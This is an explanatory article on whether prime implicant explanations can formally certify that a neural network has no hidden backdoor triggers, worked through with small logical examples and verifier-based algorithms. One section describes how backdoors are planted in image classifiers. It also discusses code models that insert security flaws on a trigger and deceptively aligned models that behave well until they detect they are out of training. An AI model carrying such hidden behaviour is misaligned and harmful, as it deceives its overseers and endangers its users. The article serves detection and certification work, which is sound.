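# Can prime implicant explanations certify that a neural network has no hidden triggers?

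## Prime implicant explanations and hidden triggers

A prime implicant explanation accounts for a single decision of a classifier, such as a neural network that sorts images into categories. It is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever permitted values the other features take. A computer program proves this guarantee logically from the network's weights, whereas most other explanation methods rely on sampling or approximation.

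A separate line of research studies backdoors. A network with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but differently when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the tester has to try an input that contains the trigger. The test set of MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, has 10,000 images of 784 pixels each. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images.

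Prime implicant explanations come with a proof, but whether they can certify that a neural network has no hidden triggers depends on what exactly the proof covers. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart in images of 256 pixels. For one image of a 0, three white pixels are enough to guarantee the classification. The proof covers every combination of values for the other 253 pixels, which means about 10^76 variants for black-and-white images. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends explanations of this kind for aerospace and structural engineering, where a system may need formal certification.

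### From implicants to explanations

A classifier is a function that maps each input to one of a finite number of classes, and that class is its decision on the input. An input consists of features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application. In the simplest case, every feature is either true or false and there are only two classes. The classifier is then a Boolean function, and a formula of propositional logic can express it.

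Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use a small classifier for college admissions. It has four features: the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has a high grade average (G), has work experience (W). The classifier admits an applicant exactly when this formula is true:

E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

In words, the applicant must have passed the exam and must also have at least one of a previous application, high grades or work experience. A literal is a feature or its negation, and a term is a conjunction of literals, such as E ∧ ¬F ∧ G. A term is an implicant of a formula if every input that satisfies the term also satisfies the formula. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if any literal is removed. The term E ∧ ¬F ∧ G is an implicant of the admission formula but not a prime one, because E ∧ ¬F is already enough.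 Admission has three prime implicants, E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ G and E ∧ W. Rejection has two, ¬E and F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W.

These five terms are absolute explanations, meaning that they describe the classifier as a whole rather than its decision on one input. The explanations of a single decision are the prime implicants that its input satisfies. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, lacks high grades and has work experience. His admission has two prime implicant explanations, E ∧ ¬F and E ∧ W, and either is enough to admit him even if his other features change.

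Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one such explanation, but a decision can have many. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, studied a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 explanations, the shortest of which fixed nine votes.

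That 2018 paper introduced the idea for Bayesian network classifiers, under the name PI-explanation. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) extended it to any model that a constraint solver can represent, including neural networks, and called it an abductive explanation. Darwiche and Hirth renamed it the sufficient reason. All three names are still in use.

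The definition carries over to features with any number of values. Let f be the classifier, x the input and S a set of its features. Write (x_S; z_rest) for the input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from some second input z. Then S is a sufficient set for x if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z in the domain.

A prime implicant explanation is a sufficient set of features that becomes insufficient if any feature is removed. The guarantee comes from sufficiency. Minimality adds that every feature in the set is needed, because if any one of them can vary along with the features outside the set, some combination of values changes the decision. A set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision is called a contrastive set. A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features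 in which the first alone is a minimal set, and so are the second and third together.

What an explanation guarantees depends heavily on the domain in the phrase "for every z in the domain." The domain is the set of values that the freed features may take, and authors choose it differently. It can contain every possible input, as in the admissions example. For neural networks it is often a small range around the input, where each freed pixel may change by at most some amount ε. A domain can also leave out inputs that could never occur. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, give the example of a pregnant male patient, whom a medical classifier need not consider.

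The choice of domain changes the explanations. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives the example of a company that shortlists graduates by the courses they took. When the domain includes every combination of courses, the explanation for one candidate is that they did not take Logic but did take Probability and Artificial Intelligence. Once impossible combinations are excluded, the explanation no longer needs Probability. Sufficiency is easier to prove over a narrower domain, so explanations tend to be shorter, but the proof covers fewer inputs.

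### The deletion algorithm

The usual way to compute an explanation is to start with all the features fixed, which is trivially a sufficient set, and try to free them one at a time. A verifier, a program that proves or refutes statements about a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs, checks after each attempt whether the decision can change. If it can, the feature goes back into the set; otherwise it stays free. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces this procedure to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

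Marques-Silva illustrates it on a decision tree with five yes-or-no features, for the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which the tree puts in class 1. Starting from all five features, the procedure runs like this:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | No | 1 stays free |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | No | 2 stays free |
| 3 | 4, 5 | Yes, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) is in class 0 | 3 goes back |
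| 4 | 3, 5 | No | 4 stays free |
| 5 | 3 | Yes, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) is in class 0 | 5 goes back |

The explanation is that features 3 and 5 both have the value 1. Finding it took five calls to the verifier, one for each feature, and an MNIST image would take 784.

One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient. The procedure puts feature 3 back because the decision could change without it, even with features 4 and 5 still fixed. Later, even fewer of the other features are fixed, so feature 3 is still needed.

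The order in which features are freed does matter, as a small example from Ignatiev and colleagues shows. Their model takes two whole numbers and returns class 2 if both are zero or below, and class 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) the class is 1. If only the first number is freed, the 2 still guarantees class 1, and if only the second is freed, the 3 does. If both are freed, class 1 is no longer guaranteed, since (0, 0) is in class 2. The input therefore has two explanations, each containing one number, and the order determines which one is found. Boumazouza and colleagues make the general point that two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together. Testing every feature separately and then freeing all those that passed is therefore unsound.

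The verifier needs the neural network written as constraints. A ReLU unit, a common type, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues write the sum as y − s, where neither y nor s is negative, and add a variable whose value, 0 or 1, determines which of the two must be zero. The unit's output is then y. The full list of constraints covers every unit in the network, the values of the fixed features, and the requirement that the class differ from the original one. If the solver proves that the list has no solution, the decision cannot change while those features stay fixed. If it finds a solution, that solution is an input with the same fixed features and a different class.

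*VeriX* (2022) applies the same procedure, but uses a dedicated neural network verifier and limits the domain to a small range around the input. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) also removes features one by one, with a lower and upper limit for each.

Exact verifiers are slow, so some methods use approximate ones that may fail to prove a true statement but never prove a false one. If the procedure puts a feature back whenever the proof fails, the result is still a sufficient set, though it may contain unnecessary features.

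### Attribution scores and anchors

The most widely used explanation methods do not provide this kind of guarantee. LIME samples points near the input and fits a simpler model to them. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes, using the Shapley value from game theory. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that seem to matter most to a network. All three produce attribution scores, which measure the importance of each feature or pixel. Marques-Silva objects that the explanations from such methods are often logically unsound, and cites one that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one. A low score for the pixels in the corner of an image does not prove that every pattern in that corner is harmless.

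Anchors come closer. An anchor is a set of features that makes the decision highly likely, though not certain, when the other features vary according to some probability distribution. Shih and colleagues describe anchors as a probabilistic extension of prime implicant explanations, for which the probability that the decision stays the same is exactly 1. Even a small chance of a different decision can leave room for a trigger. In black-and-white images with every combination of pixels equally likely, a particular three-by-three pattern in a given corner appears in one image out of 512. An anchor that holds with 99% probability can still allow this pattern to change the class every time it appears.

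### Backdoors, triggers and deception

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) describes the standard example of a backdoor. An attacker pastes a small white square into the top-left corner of some of the training images, say 20%, and gives all the altered images the same label. A network trained on this mixture performs normally on clean images, but if the square is added to a new image, the network will probably assign the attacker's label, whatever the image shows. The square is the trigger, and the attacker's label is the target class. The backdoor is the hidden behaviour together with its trigger. An attacker can also install a backdoor by editing the weights of a trained network.

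A trigger's success rate is the share of inputs containing it on which the network produces the target behaviour. A perfect trigger works on every input it can be added to, but Pham and Sun note that real attacks usually fall short of that. Networks that nobody has tampered with can also have triggers, which are called natural triggers.

Language models can have backdoors too. Suppose a model writes sound code unless the prompt mentions a certain year, in which case it inserts a security flaw. The trigger is the mention of the year, and the target is a behaviour rather than a class. A prompt can convey the year in many wordings, so this trigger is harder to specify than a white square with fixed pixels.

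For the purpose of certification, a model is deceptive if it behaves normally under testing and differently under a hidden condition. It need not intend to mislead, and the origin of the condition does not matter. *AI sleeper agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about research by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes two origins. In model poisoning, someone deliberately trains the hidden behaviour into the model. In deceptive instrumental alignment, a model comes to recognise that it is in training and behaves well for that reason, while its real goals are different.

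The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the second case as a special kind of backdoor, with ordinary training in place of the attacker. Its trigger is a "defection trigger", a clue that the model is no longer in training. On typical training inputs, such a model behaves almost identically to a trustworthy one, so ordinary tests are unlikely to tell them apart. ARC also notes that the analogy is imperfect, because a defection trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, which is hard to define formally.

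### What a certificate of absence must specify

The statement that a network has no backdoor is too vague to prove. A certificate is a checkable proof that a stated class of triggers does not exist, and it has to specify the class, the inputs, the success rate and the domain.

Pham and Sun consider only triggers that are stamps of a given height and width, with the same stamp in the same position on every image. They leave out triggers that vary freely from one image to the next, because an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to one image until the network gets it wrong, amounts to a trigger made for that image alone. Ruling out all such triggers would also require proving that the network withstands adversarial attacks, which is itself a hard problem.

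The inputs are those the attacker might add the trigger to. Pham and Sun define success over a chosen test set, so they define the absence of a trigger only relative to that set. A certificate for handwritten digits doesn't cover photographs of digits on house fronts.

A certificate rules out only triggers that reach a chosen success rate. A proof that no trigger works every time still allows for one that works 99 times out of 100, which would satisfy most attackers. Lowering the threshold makes the certificate stronger, but if a single success counted as a backdoor, hardly any network would pass, because changing a few pixels is often enough to make a network misclassify one particular image.

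The domain determines which values the features in the trigger may take. Pham and Sun let every pixel of the stamp take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Many verifiers check much smaller changes. A proof for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel does not cover a white square stamped on a black corner, because the stamp changes those pixels by 1.

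## What a single explanation proves about triggers

A trigger works on an input if adding it changes the decision. Suppose S is a sufficient set for an input x, and a trigger changes only features outside S. The altered input matches x on every feature in S. The proof of sufficiency covers all such inputs, so the decision stays the same. Any trigger that works on x must therefore change at least one feature in S.

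The argument requires that the domain contain the altered input. For now, let the domain contain every possible input.

A small explanation can rule out most trigger positions for its own input. In Darwiche's example, three white pixels guarantee the classification of one 16-by-16 image as a 0. A three-by-three stamp fits into the image in 196 positions, and each pixel lies under at most nine of them. At least 169 positions therefore avoid all three white pixels, and a stamp in any of those positions cannot change the decision on that image, whatever its pattern.

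### Safe regions

A tester may suspect a particular part of the input, such as the bottom-right corner of an image. Call a region P safe for x if no change confined to P alters the decision on x. In symbols, P is safe for x when

f(x_outside P; z_P) = f(x) for every z in the domain.

By the definition of a sufficient set, a region P is safe for x exactly when all the features outside P form a sufficient set for x.

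*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) describes how one verifier call determines whether any pattern inside P changes the decision on x. The call fixes the features outside P and lets those inside P vary, and the verifier either proves that no such pattern exists or returns one. For a three-by-three corner of an MNIST image, the call fixes 775 pixels and frees nine.

The test needs only a sufficient set, but making that set minimal enlarges the safe region. Each feature that the deletion algorithm frees joins the safe region, and when the algorithm finishes, adding any other feature would make the region unsafe. The finished explanation then proves, with no further calls, that any region is safe if it shares no features with the explanation.

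A region P that overlaps the explanation may still be safe, because the same decision can have another explanation that avoids P. P is safe for x if and only if at least one explanation of the decision contains no feature from P. Such an explanation is sufficient for the decision, so P is safe. Conversely, if P is safe, the features outside P are sufficient, and the deletion algorithm can reduce them to an explanation with no feature from P.

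Darwiche and Hirth proved this rule in a study of discrimination. Their region consists of protected features, such as gender, and they call a decision biased if changing only protected features could alter it. They show that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its explanations contains a protected feature. In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and either passed the exam, are male or come from a rich town. Gender and home town are protected. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town. One explanation of his admission is his grades and gender, and the other is his grades and home town. The decision is biased because each explanation contains a protected feature, even though no protected feature appears in both.

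### A backdoor with four features

A very small classifier is enough to show what explanations reveal about a trigger. It has four features, a, b, s and t, each either 0 or 1. The intended rule accepts an input if a and b are both 1. The backdoored rule also accepts every input in which s and t are both 1:

f = (a ∧ b) ∨ (s ∧ t)

The trigger is s = t = 1 and the target class is "accept". The trigger is perfect because it forces acceptance whatever a and b are. The table lists the decisions of both rules on three inputs, with all the explanations for each decision.

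| Input | Intended rule | Backdoored rule |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1, s = 0, t = 0 | Accept: {a = 1, b = 1} | Accept: {a = 1, b = 1} |
| a = 0, b = 1, s = 0, t = 0 | Reject: {a = 0} | Reject: {a = 0, s = 0} and {a = 0, t = 0} |
| a = 0, b = 1, s = 1, t = 1 | Reject: {a = 0} | Accept: {s = 1, t = 1} |

When a = b = 1 and s = t = 0, both rules accept for the same reason. The explanation {a = 1, b = 1} proves that s and t cannot change this decision. It does not reveal the trigger, because the trigger can only cause acceptance and the classifier already accepts this input. A tester who explains only inputs from the target class can therefore miss even a perfect trigger, and the tester usually doesn't know which class the attacker chose. The region {s, t} is safe for the four inputs with a = b = 1 and unsafe for the other twelve.

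With a = 0 instead, the classifier rejects the input. The intended rule guarantees rejection whenever a = 0, but the backdoored rule still accepts the input if s and t are both 1. An explanation must therefore also fix s or t at 0 to block the trigger. Either one is enough, so there are two explanations, {a = 0, s = 0} and {a = 0, t = 0}, and each contains only one trigger feature.

A tester also cannot assume that combining two safe regions gives a safe region. The explanation {a = 0, s = 0} shows that the region {b, t} is safe, and {a = 0, t = 0} shows that {b, s} is safe, but the combined region {b, s, t} is unsafe because it contains the whole trigger.

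The deletion algorithm can reveal more about the trigger while it runs than its final result does. Suppose it tests the features in the order a, b, s, t. It keeps a fixed, because the classifier would accept the input if a were 1, and then frees b and s. When it tries to free t as well, the verifier returns a counterexample that changes the decision. Since a is still 0, this counterexample must have s = t = 1, so it contains the trigger. In an image classifier, hundreds of pixels may be free by the time a check fails, and the verifier can return any image with a different class. That image may look like another digit or noise and need not contain the attacker's stamp.

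If s appears in any explanation, it affects the classifier's decision on some input. Darwiche and Hirth show that if any explanation contains a protected feature, the classifier makes a biased decision on some input, though not necessarily on the one explained. For example, s appears in one of the explanations for rejecting the input a = 0, b = 1, s = t = 0, even though changing s alone cannot alter that rejection. The value of s does decide the outcome when a = 0 and t = 1.

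A classifier can depend on a feature without having a backdoor. In the example, s is suspicious only because the intended rule ignores it. Nobody has a comparable rule for recognising handwritten digits. Almost any pixel may help a network recognise digits, and the network's explanations can contain many pixels.

### Contrastive sets

Explanations list what keeps a decision in place. Contrastive sets list what could change it. A set C of features is contrastive for x if

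f(x_outside C; z_C) ≠ f(x) for some z in the domain.

A region is contrastive exactly when it is not safe, so the same verifier call decides both. The rejected input a = 0, b = 1, s = t = 0 has two minimal contrastive sets, {a} and {s, t}. The set {s, t} is the complete trigger, but each explanation contains only one of s and t.

Bassan and Katz show that every explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, the explanation would guarantee a decision that changing the contrastive set could alter. A single-pixel trigger therefore appears in every explanation of every clean input on which it works. Different explanations can contain different pixels of a larger trigger, as with s and t. This relation is part of a duality theorem, under which a decision's explanations determine its minimal contrastive sets and vice versa.

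*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) describes contrastive explanations as necessary reasons for a decision. In the four-feature example, rejection has two necessary reasons: that a is 0, and that s or t is 0. An input must meet both before either prime implicant explanation can apply to it. In the paper's admissions example, one necessary reason for admitting an applicant called Luna is that she comes from a rich town, since the classifier would otherwise reject her.

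Contrastive sets would be a more direct way to search for triggers if they were rare, but they are common in neural networks. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that the features changed by any adversarial example form a contrastive set. Bassan and Katz point out that changing one pixel is sometimes enough to change the classification. The definition also does not distinguish legitimate sets from illegitimate ones. Both {a} and {s, t} satisfy it, although changing a from 0 to 1 is how an applicant is supposed to gain acceptance and setting s and t to 1 is the attack. A trigger differs because the same pattern works on many inputs, which a tester cannot see from one input.

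### Explaining a decision that a trigger has changed

A single explanation is much more useful to someone who already has a triggered input. The backdoored rule accepts the input a = 0, b = 1, s = t = 1, and the only explanation for that decision is {s = 1, t = 1}, which is the trigger.

This is partly an instance of a general result. Let x be a clean input, x′ the same input with the trigger added, and T the set of features whose values the trigger changed. If f(x′) ≠ f(x), then every explanation of the decision on x′ contains at least one feature from T.

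Suppose, for contradiction, that some explanation S′ of the decision on x′ contains no feature from T. The inputs x and x′ differ only on T, so they have the same values on S′. Since S′ is sufficient for the decision on x′, every input with those values receives the class f(x′). That includes x, so f(x) = f(x′), which contradicts the assumption that the trigger changed the decision.

The proof does not use minimality, so the result holds for any sufficient set, including the larger ones that approximate verifiers produce. The proof also assumes nothing about the network's architecture or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

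The result guarantees that the explanation contains at least one trigger feature, but the rest may be ordinary. Suppose the trigger worked only when b = 1, and the rule was (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ s ∧ t). The explanation of the triggered input would then be {b = 1, s = 1, t = 1}. If a trigger is perfect, its features are sufficient by themselves, so there is always an explanation that contains only trigger features. The deletion algorithm finds such an explanation if it tries to free all the other features first.

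The result also requires that the trigger changed the decision. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) happen to use the same four-feature formula in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. They give two explanations for the input in which all four features are 1, {a = 1, b = 1} and {s = 1, t = 1} in the notation used here. An algorithm that computes only one explanation may return {a = 1, b = 1} even though the trigger is present, because the classifier would have accepted this input without the trigger.

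A prime implicant explanation gives an investigator strong evidence about a suspicious decision. If the full explanation of an acceptance consists of the values of two fields that should have no influence, it proves that those values force acceptance whatever the other fields contain, so a perfect trigger exists.

Explanations may also help to flag odd inputs as they arrive. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) tested networks trained on MNIST digits with digits, traffic signs and everyday photographs, and used the size of each explanation to tell the other images from digits. This worked better than using the network's confidence. However, a traffic sign differs from a digit almost everywhere, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method would detect a small stamp on an otherwise normal digit.

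All of these uses require a triggered input. In the four-feature example, a quarter of all possible inputs contain the trigger, so a tester would soon find one. With images, explanations have the same limitation as ordinary testing, because a tester who explains decisions only on clean images will never see an explanation like {s = 1, t = 1}.

### Allowing only small changes

Everything so far assumed that freed features could take any value. Huang and Marques-Silva define a restricted version, in which the altered input must stay within a distance ε of the original. A set S is then sufficient for x if

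f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) whenever (x_S; z_rest) is within distance ε of x.

The distance can be the number of features that change, the sum of the changes or the largest single change, among other measures.

Their example has three numerical features. The classifier returns class 1 if x₁ is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), which is in class 1. Without a limit on distance from the input, the only explanation contains all three features. If the changes may total at most 1, the explanation shrinks to x₁ alone, because x₂ + x₃ can reach only 3 while 4x₁ stays at 4. A pattern that sets x₃ to 4 would still change the decision, even though x₃ is no longer in the explanation.

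Limiting how many features may change can also hide the trigger in the four-feature classifier. Suppose the rejected input is a = 0, b = 1, s = t = 0. If at most one feature may change, s and t cannot both become 1, so {a = 0} is sufficient and the backdoored rule has the same explanation as the intended one. If two features may change, s and t can both become 1, and {a = 0} is no longer sufficient.

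For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel separately, and then a trigger of any size can go undetected. Suppose the four features are pixels with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the classifier treats a pixel as 1 if it is brighter than 0.5. If each pixel may change by at most 0.1, no dark pixel can become bright, so the empty set is sufficient for the rejected input. The triggered input also has an empty explanation, because s and t cannot become dark. The result about changed decisions no longer applies, because its proof requires the clean input to lie within the domain of the triggered one.

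Huang and Marques-Silva restrict the distance mainly because it makes explanations easier to compute. Their method can use any tool that searches for adversarial examples and meets a few conditions, and such tools have improved greatly. The restricted guarantee is also valuable in itself, because it rules out adversarial examples within ε as long as the features in the explanation stay fixed.

### Allowing only realistic inputs

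Another kind of restriction leaves out inputs that could not, or normally would not, occur. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) argue for it in *Hard to Explain*, using the example of a classifier that separates images of the digits 0 and 1. Some set of pixels may guarantee the class "0" for every image of a digit 0 or 1, but fail if the remaining pixels can form part of a cat. An ordinary sufficient set then needs extra pixels just to rule out images the user doesn't care about.

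The example of the shortlisted graduates showed that such a restriction can shorten an explanation. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* also proves that the restriction never lengthens the shortest explanation, because every explanation computed without the constraints contains one computed with them.

Amir and colleagues express the restriction with a detector π, which returns 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A set S is sufficient for x if

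f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z with π(x_S; z_rest) = 1.

Now suppose that s and t are never both 1 in realistic inputs. For the rejected input, {a = 0} becomes sufficient, because the only counterexamples had s = t = 1. The explanation is again the same as under the intended rule.

Trying more inputs does not help. In the paper on constraints, explanations must not depend on how a classifier treats unrealistic inputs, so two classifiers that agree on all realistic inputs must have identical explanations. The intended rule and the backdoored rule differ only when s and t are both 1. When such inputs are excluded as unrealistic, the two rules cannot be distinguished even by using the explanations of all realistic inputs together.

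Cooper and Amgoud also drop an explanation if another one covers all the same realistic inputs and more. They consider a classifier that returns class 1 for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, they keep the explanation "woman" and drop "pregnant", since every pregnant patient is a woman. But if a faulty or malicious record describes a pregnant man, "pregnant" is the only explanation of the classifier's decision.

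They also study explanations that need to hold only on a sample of inputs, which makes them fast to compute even for a classifier whose workings are unknown. In their sample of six inputs for the four-feature formula, a = 1 never occurs together with b = 0, so {a = 1} counts as an explanation for accepting the input in which every feature is 1. But the classifier rejects the input in which a = 1 and the other three features are 0, so the explanation fails there. This kind of explanation offers no more protection than ordinary testing against a trigger that never appears in the sample.

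Restricting an explanation to realistic inputs is safe only if an attacker cannot produce the excluded inputs. For example, software that converts a month into twelve yes-or-no features can ensure that exactly one of them is true. An attacker who can only choose the month cannot produce any other combination, so it is safe to exclude the others. The paper on constraints assumes that excluded inputs are impossible in this way. If s = t = 1 is merely absent from the data collected so far, an attacker can still use it, and its rarity makes it a good trigger.

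A learned detector can turn the weaker kind of restriction into the stronger one if the deployed system refuses every input the detector marks as unrealistic. A trigger would then work only if it passed the detector, and an explanation computed with the same detector would cover any trigger that did. Amir and colleagues note that good detectors are hard to build and may have to be far more complex than the classifier. They also prove, under mild conditions, that explaining the classifier's decisions on realistic inputs is at least as hard as explaining the detector's decisions.

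## What it takes to rule out triggers for the whole classifier

An explanation of one decision restricts triggers on one input, but a certificate for the whole classifier has to cover every input, including those nobody has examined. How much work this takes depends on the claim. A single well-chosen input can prove that no pattern in some region works on every input, but it takes many inputs to prove that no pattern in that region works on most of them. In most of this section, the domain again contains every possible input.

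### Perfect triggers are implicants

Let a trigger set the features in T to the values v. It is perfect for a target class c if

f(x_outside T; v) = c for every input x.

Taken over all inputs x, the altered inputs are exactly the inputs that have the values v on T. The condition therefore means that every input with these values belongs to class c, which is what it means for the values to be an implicant of the statement "the output is c". The minimal perfect triggers are the prime implicants of this statement, which are the absolute explanations of c.

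This holds for any number of classes. Darwiche represents a classifier by one formula for each class, and a perfect trigger for a class is an implicant of that class's formula. His implicants can also allow a feature to take several values, which is useful for images. For example, a nine-pixel trigger might work whenever all nine pixels have a brightness from 128 to 255, the top of the scale. Listing its exact patterns would take 128⁹ entries, or about 10^19, but a single implicant that allows each pixel any value in that range covers them all.

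A complete list of the absolute explanations of c would contain every minimal perfect trigger for c, along with every legitimate rule. In the four-feature example, the list for acceptance is {a = 1, b = 1} and {s = 1, t = 1}. One is the intended rule and the other is the backdoor, but as with contrastive sets, their logical form does not show which is which. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) similarly shows that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, backdoor attacks are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. The guarantee for the paper's own detection method depends on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

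The list also has to be complete, and a set of rules can reproduce the classifier exactly without being complete. Darwiche and Hirth give the example (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z). These two rules describe the classifier fully, yet X ∧ Y also makes the output true, since one of the rules applies whatever Z is. An auditor who checked only the two rules would miss X ∧ Y.

A complete list of minimal perfect triggers can be too long to write out. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) considers a classifier that returns 1 when at least half of its features are 1. Any half of the features, all set to 1, is then a minimal perfect trigger for class 1. With 784 black-and-white pixels, there are about 10^234 such triggers.

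One way to keep the search manageable is to look only for patterns of a simple form. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies conditions that every input in a class must meet, so any input that violates one is put in a different class. Its example is a classifier that grants loans only to men. If "male" is necessary for a loan, then "not male" is a one-feature perfect trigger for refusal. The conditions are built from statements that a feature has a certain value, or that two features are equal or unequal. For 784 black-and-white pixels, there are only about 615,000 such statements. However, this search would miss the backdoor in the four-feature example, because the backdoor requires rejected inputs to satisfy "s = 0 or t = 0", which conditions of this form cannot express.

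Even a complete list can miss a trigger that works only on realistic inputs. A stamp that fools a network on every photograph but fails on one image of random noise is not an implicant, so it would not be on the list.

### The duality theorem

Explanations of the other classes also restrict c's triggers. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019) that every absolute explanation of a class conflicts with every pattern that forces a different class, meaning that the two give different values to at least one feature.

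Let E be a pattern that forces class d, and let p be a pattern that forces a different class c. Suppose they do not conflict. Then we can construct an input that contains both by giving the features in E and p the values they require and filling in the rest arbitrarily. This input belongs to d because it contains E, and to c because it contains p. But a classifier assigns each input only one class, so E and p must conflict.

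The paper illustrates the theorem with a textbook example about whether a customer will wait for a table in a restaurant. Two patterns force the answer "yes":

- The restaurant has some patrons, and the estimated wait is at most an hour.
- It is a weekend, the price is not in the top bracket, and the estimated wait is at most an hour.

An estimated wait of more than an hour forces "no" and conflicts with both. By definition, it is a perfect one-feature trigger, though it is also a sensible reason to leave.

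Ignatiev and his co-authors use the term "counterexample" for a minimal pattern that forces another class. They show how to compute all the counterexamples to a class from all its explanations, and vice versa. Their algorithm for listing the explanations of c starts with the empty pattern and uses a verifier to check whether it forces c. If it does, the algorithm saves the pattern. If not, the verifier returns an input from another class, and the algorithm reduces this input to a counterexample by deleting features one at a time. The next candidate is a smallest pattern that conflicts with every counterexample found so far. When no candidates are left, the lists of explanations and minimal perfect triggers are both complete.

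The experiments ran the algorithm on neural networks that distinguish two digits, such as 5 and 6. A whole image would have had too many explanations, so the experiments made every pixel black or white and varied only a small patch of pixels that seemed crucial to the decision. For an image of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and each of them was an explanation by itself. As long as that one pixel stayed black, the network answered "5", whatever colours the other 19 had. Among the roughly one million possible patterns in the patch, the only counterexample was the one with all 20 pixels white, which changed the answer to "6". An image of a 6 with a seven-pixel patch gave the same result with the colours reversed. In each case, the pixels outside the patch were fixed as they were in that image, so the explanations apply only to that image and not to the whole network.

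### How large a perfect trigger must be

The duality theorem gives a lower bound on the size of a perfect trigger. Suppose a tester has explained decisions on inputs outside class c and found m explanations, no two of which share a feature. A perfect trigger for c must conflict with every one of these explanations, so it must contain at least one feature from each. Since the explanations have no features in common, the trigger must have at least m features.

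In the four-feature example, the classifier rejects the input in which every feature is 0. Two of the explanations for this, {a = 0, s = 0} and {b = 0, t = 0}, do not overlap, so a perfect trigger for acceptance must have at least two features, and {s = 1, t = 1} has exactly two. The experiment with the digit 5 also meets the bound exactly. It found 20 non-overlapping explanations, and the only pattern that changed the decision used 20 pixels.

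The bound holds even if the explanations are not minimal or come from different inputs. It also applies to triggers that fail on some inputs, as long as they work on the explained ones. If m inputs outside c have explanations that do not overlap, a trigger with k features can work on at most k of those inputs.

For images, the bound is usually too weak to be useful. If each explanation of an MNIST image contains 200 of its 784 pixels, at most three explanations fit without overlapping, since four would need 800 pixels. The tester can conclude only that a perfect trigger has at least three pixels, but even a three-by-three stamp has nine. Ruling out every nine-pixel trigger would take ten non-overlapping explanations, averaging at most 78 pixels each.

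The position of an explanation is more informative than its size. A perfect trigger for class c must work on every input outside c, so one failure rules it out. If an explanation of even one input outside c avoids a region P, then P contains no perfect trigger for c. In Darwiche's example, the three-pixel explanation of a 0 leaves at least 169 stamp positions untouched, so none of them can hold a perfect trigger for the digit 1.

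This test can succeed even when explanations are large. A three-by-three stamp fits into an MNIST image in 676 positions. If an explanation's 200 pixels were scattered at random, they would all fall outside any given position about 7% of the time. A tester could then expect to rule out perfect triggers in most positions after explaining a few dozen images. The pixels in real explanations are not scattered at random, but the tester can also check each position directly with one verifier call.

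### Triggers that work on only some inputs

A useful certificate must also limit the success rate of imperfect triggers. Let q be the share of inputs outside class c for which a region P is safe. A trigger inside P fails on all of these inputs. Its success rate on inputs outside c is therefore at most

1 − q.

In the four-feature example, the classifier rejects nine of the 16 inputs. The region {b, t} is safe for the four rejected inputs in which a = s = 0, so a trigger in this region can work on at most the other five. The pattern b = t = 1 works on all five.

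The value of q depends on the region but not on the pattern, so one estimate covers every pattern in P. If a verifier proves that P is safe for 950 out of 1,000 randomly chosen images outside c, then no trigger in P works on more than 5% of these images. To extend this limit to all images from the same source, the tester has to add about four percentage points for sampling error, using Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence. If the result is the same at each of the 676 positions of a three-by-three stamp, a limit that covers all positions at once needs about seven points instead of four.

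*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) applies the same reasoning to universal perturbations, where an attacker adds the same small change to every image. If a verifier checks three images separately and proves that no permitted change alters the decision on one of them, the network's accuracy on the three is at least one third under any shared perturbation.

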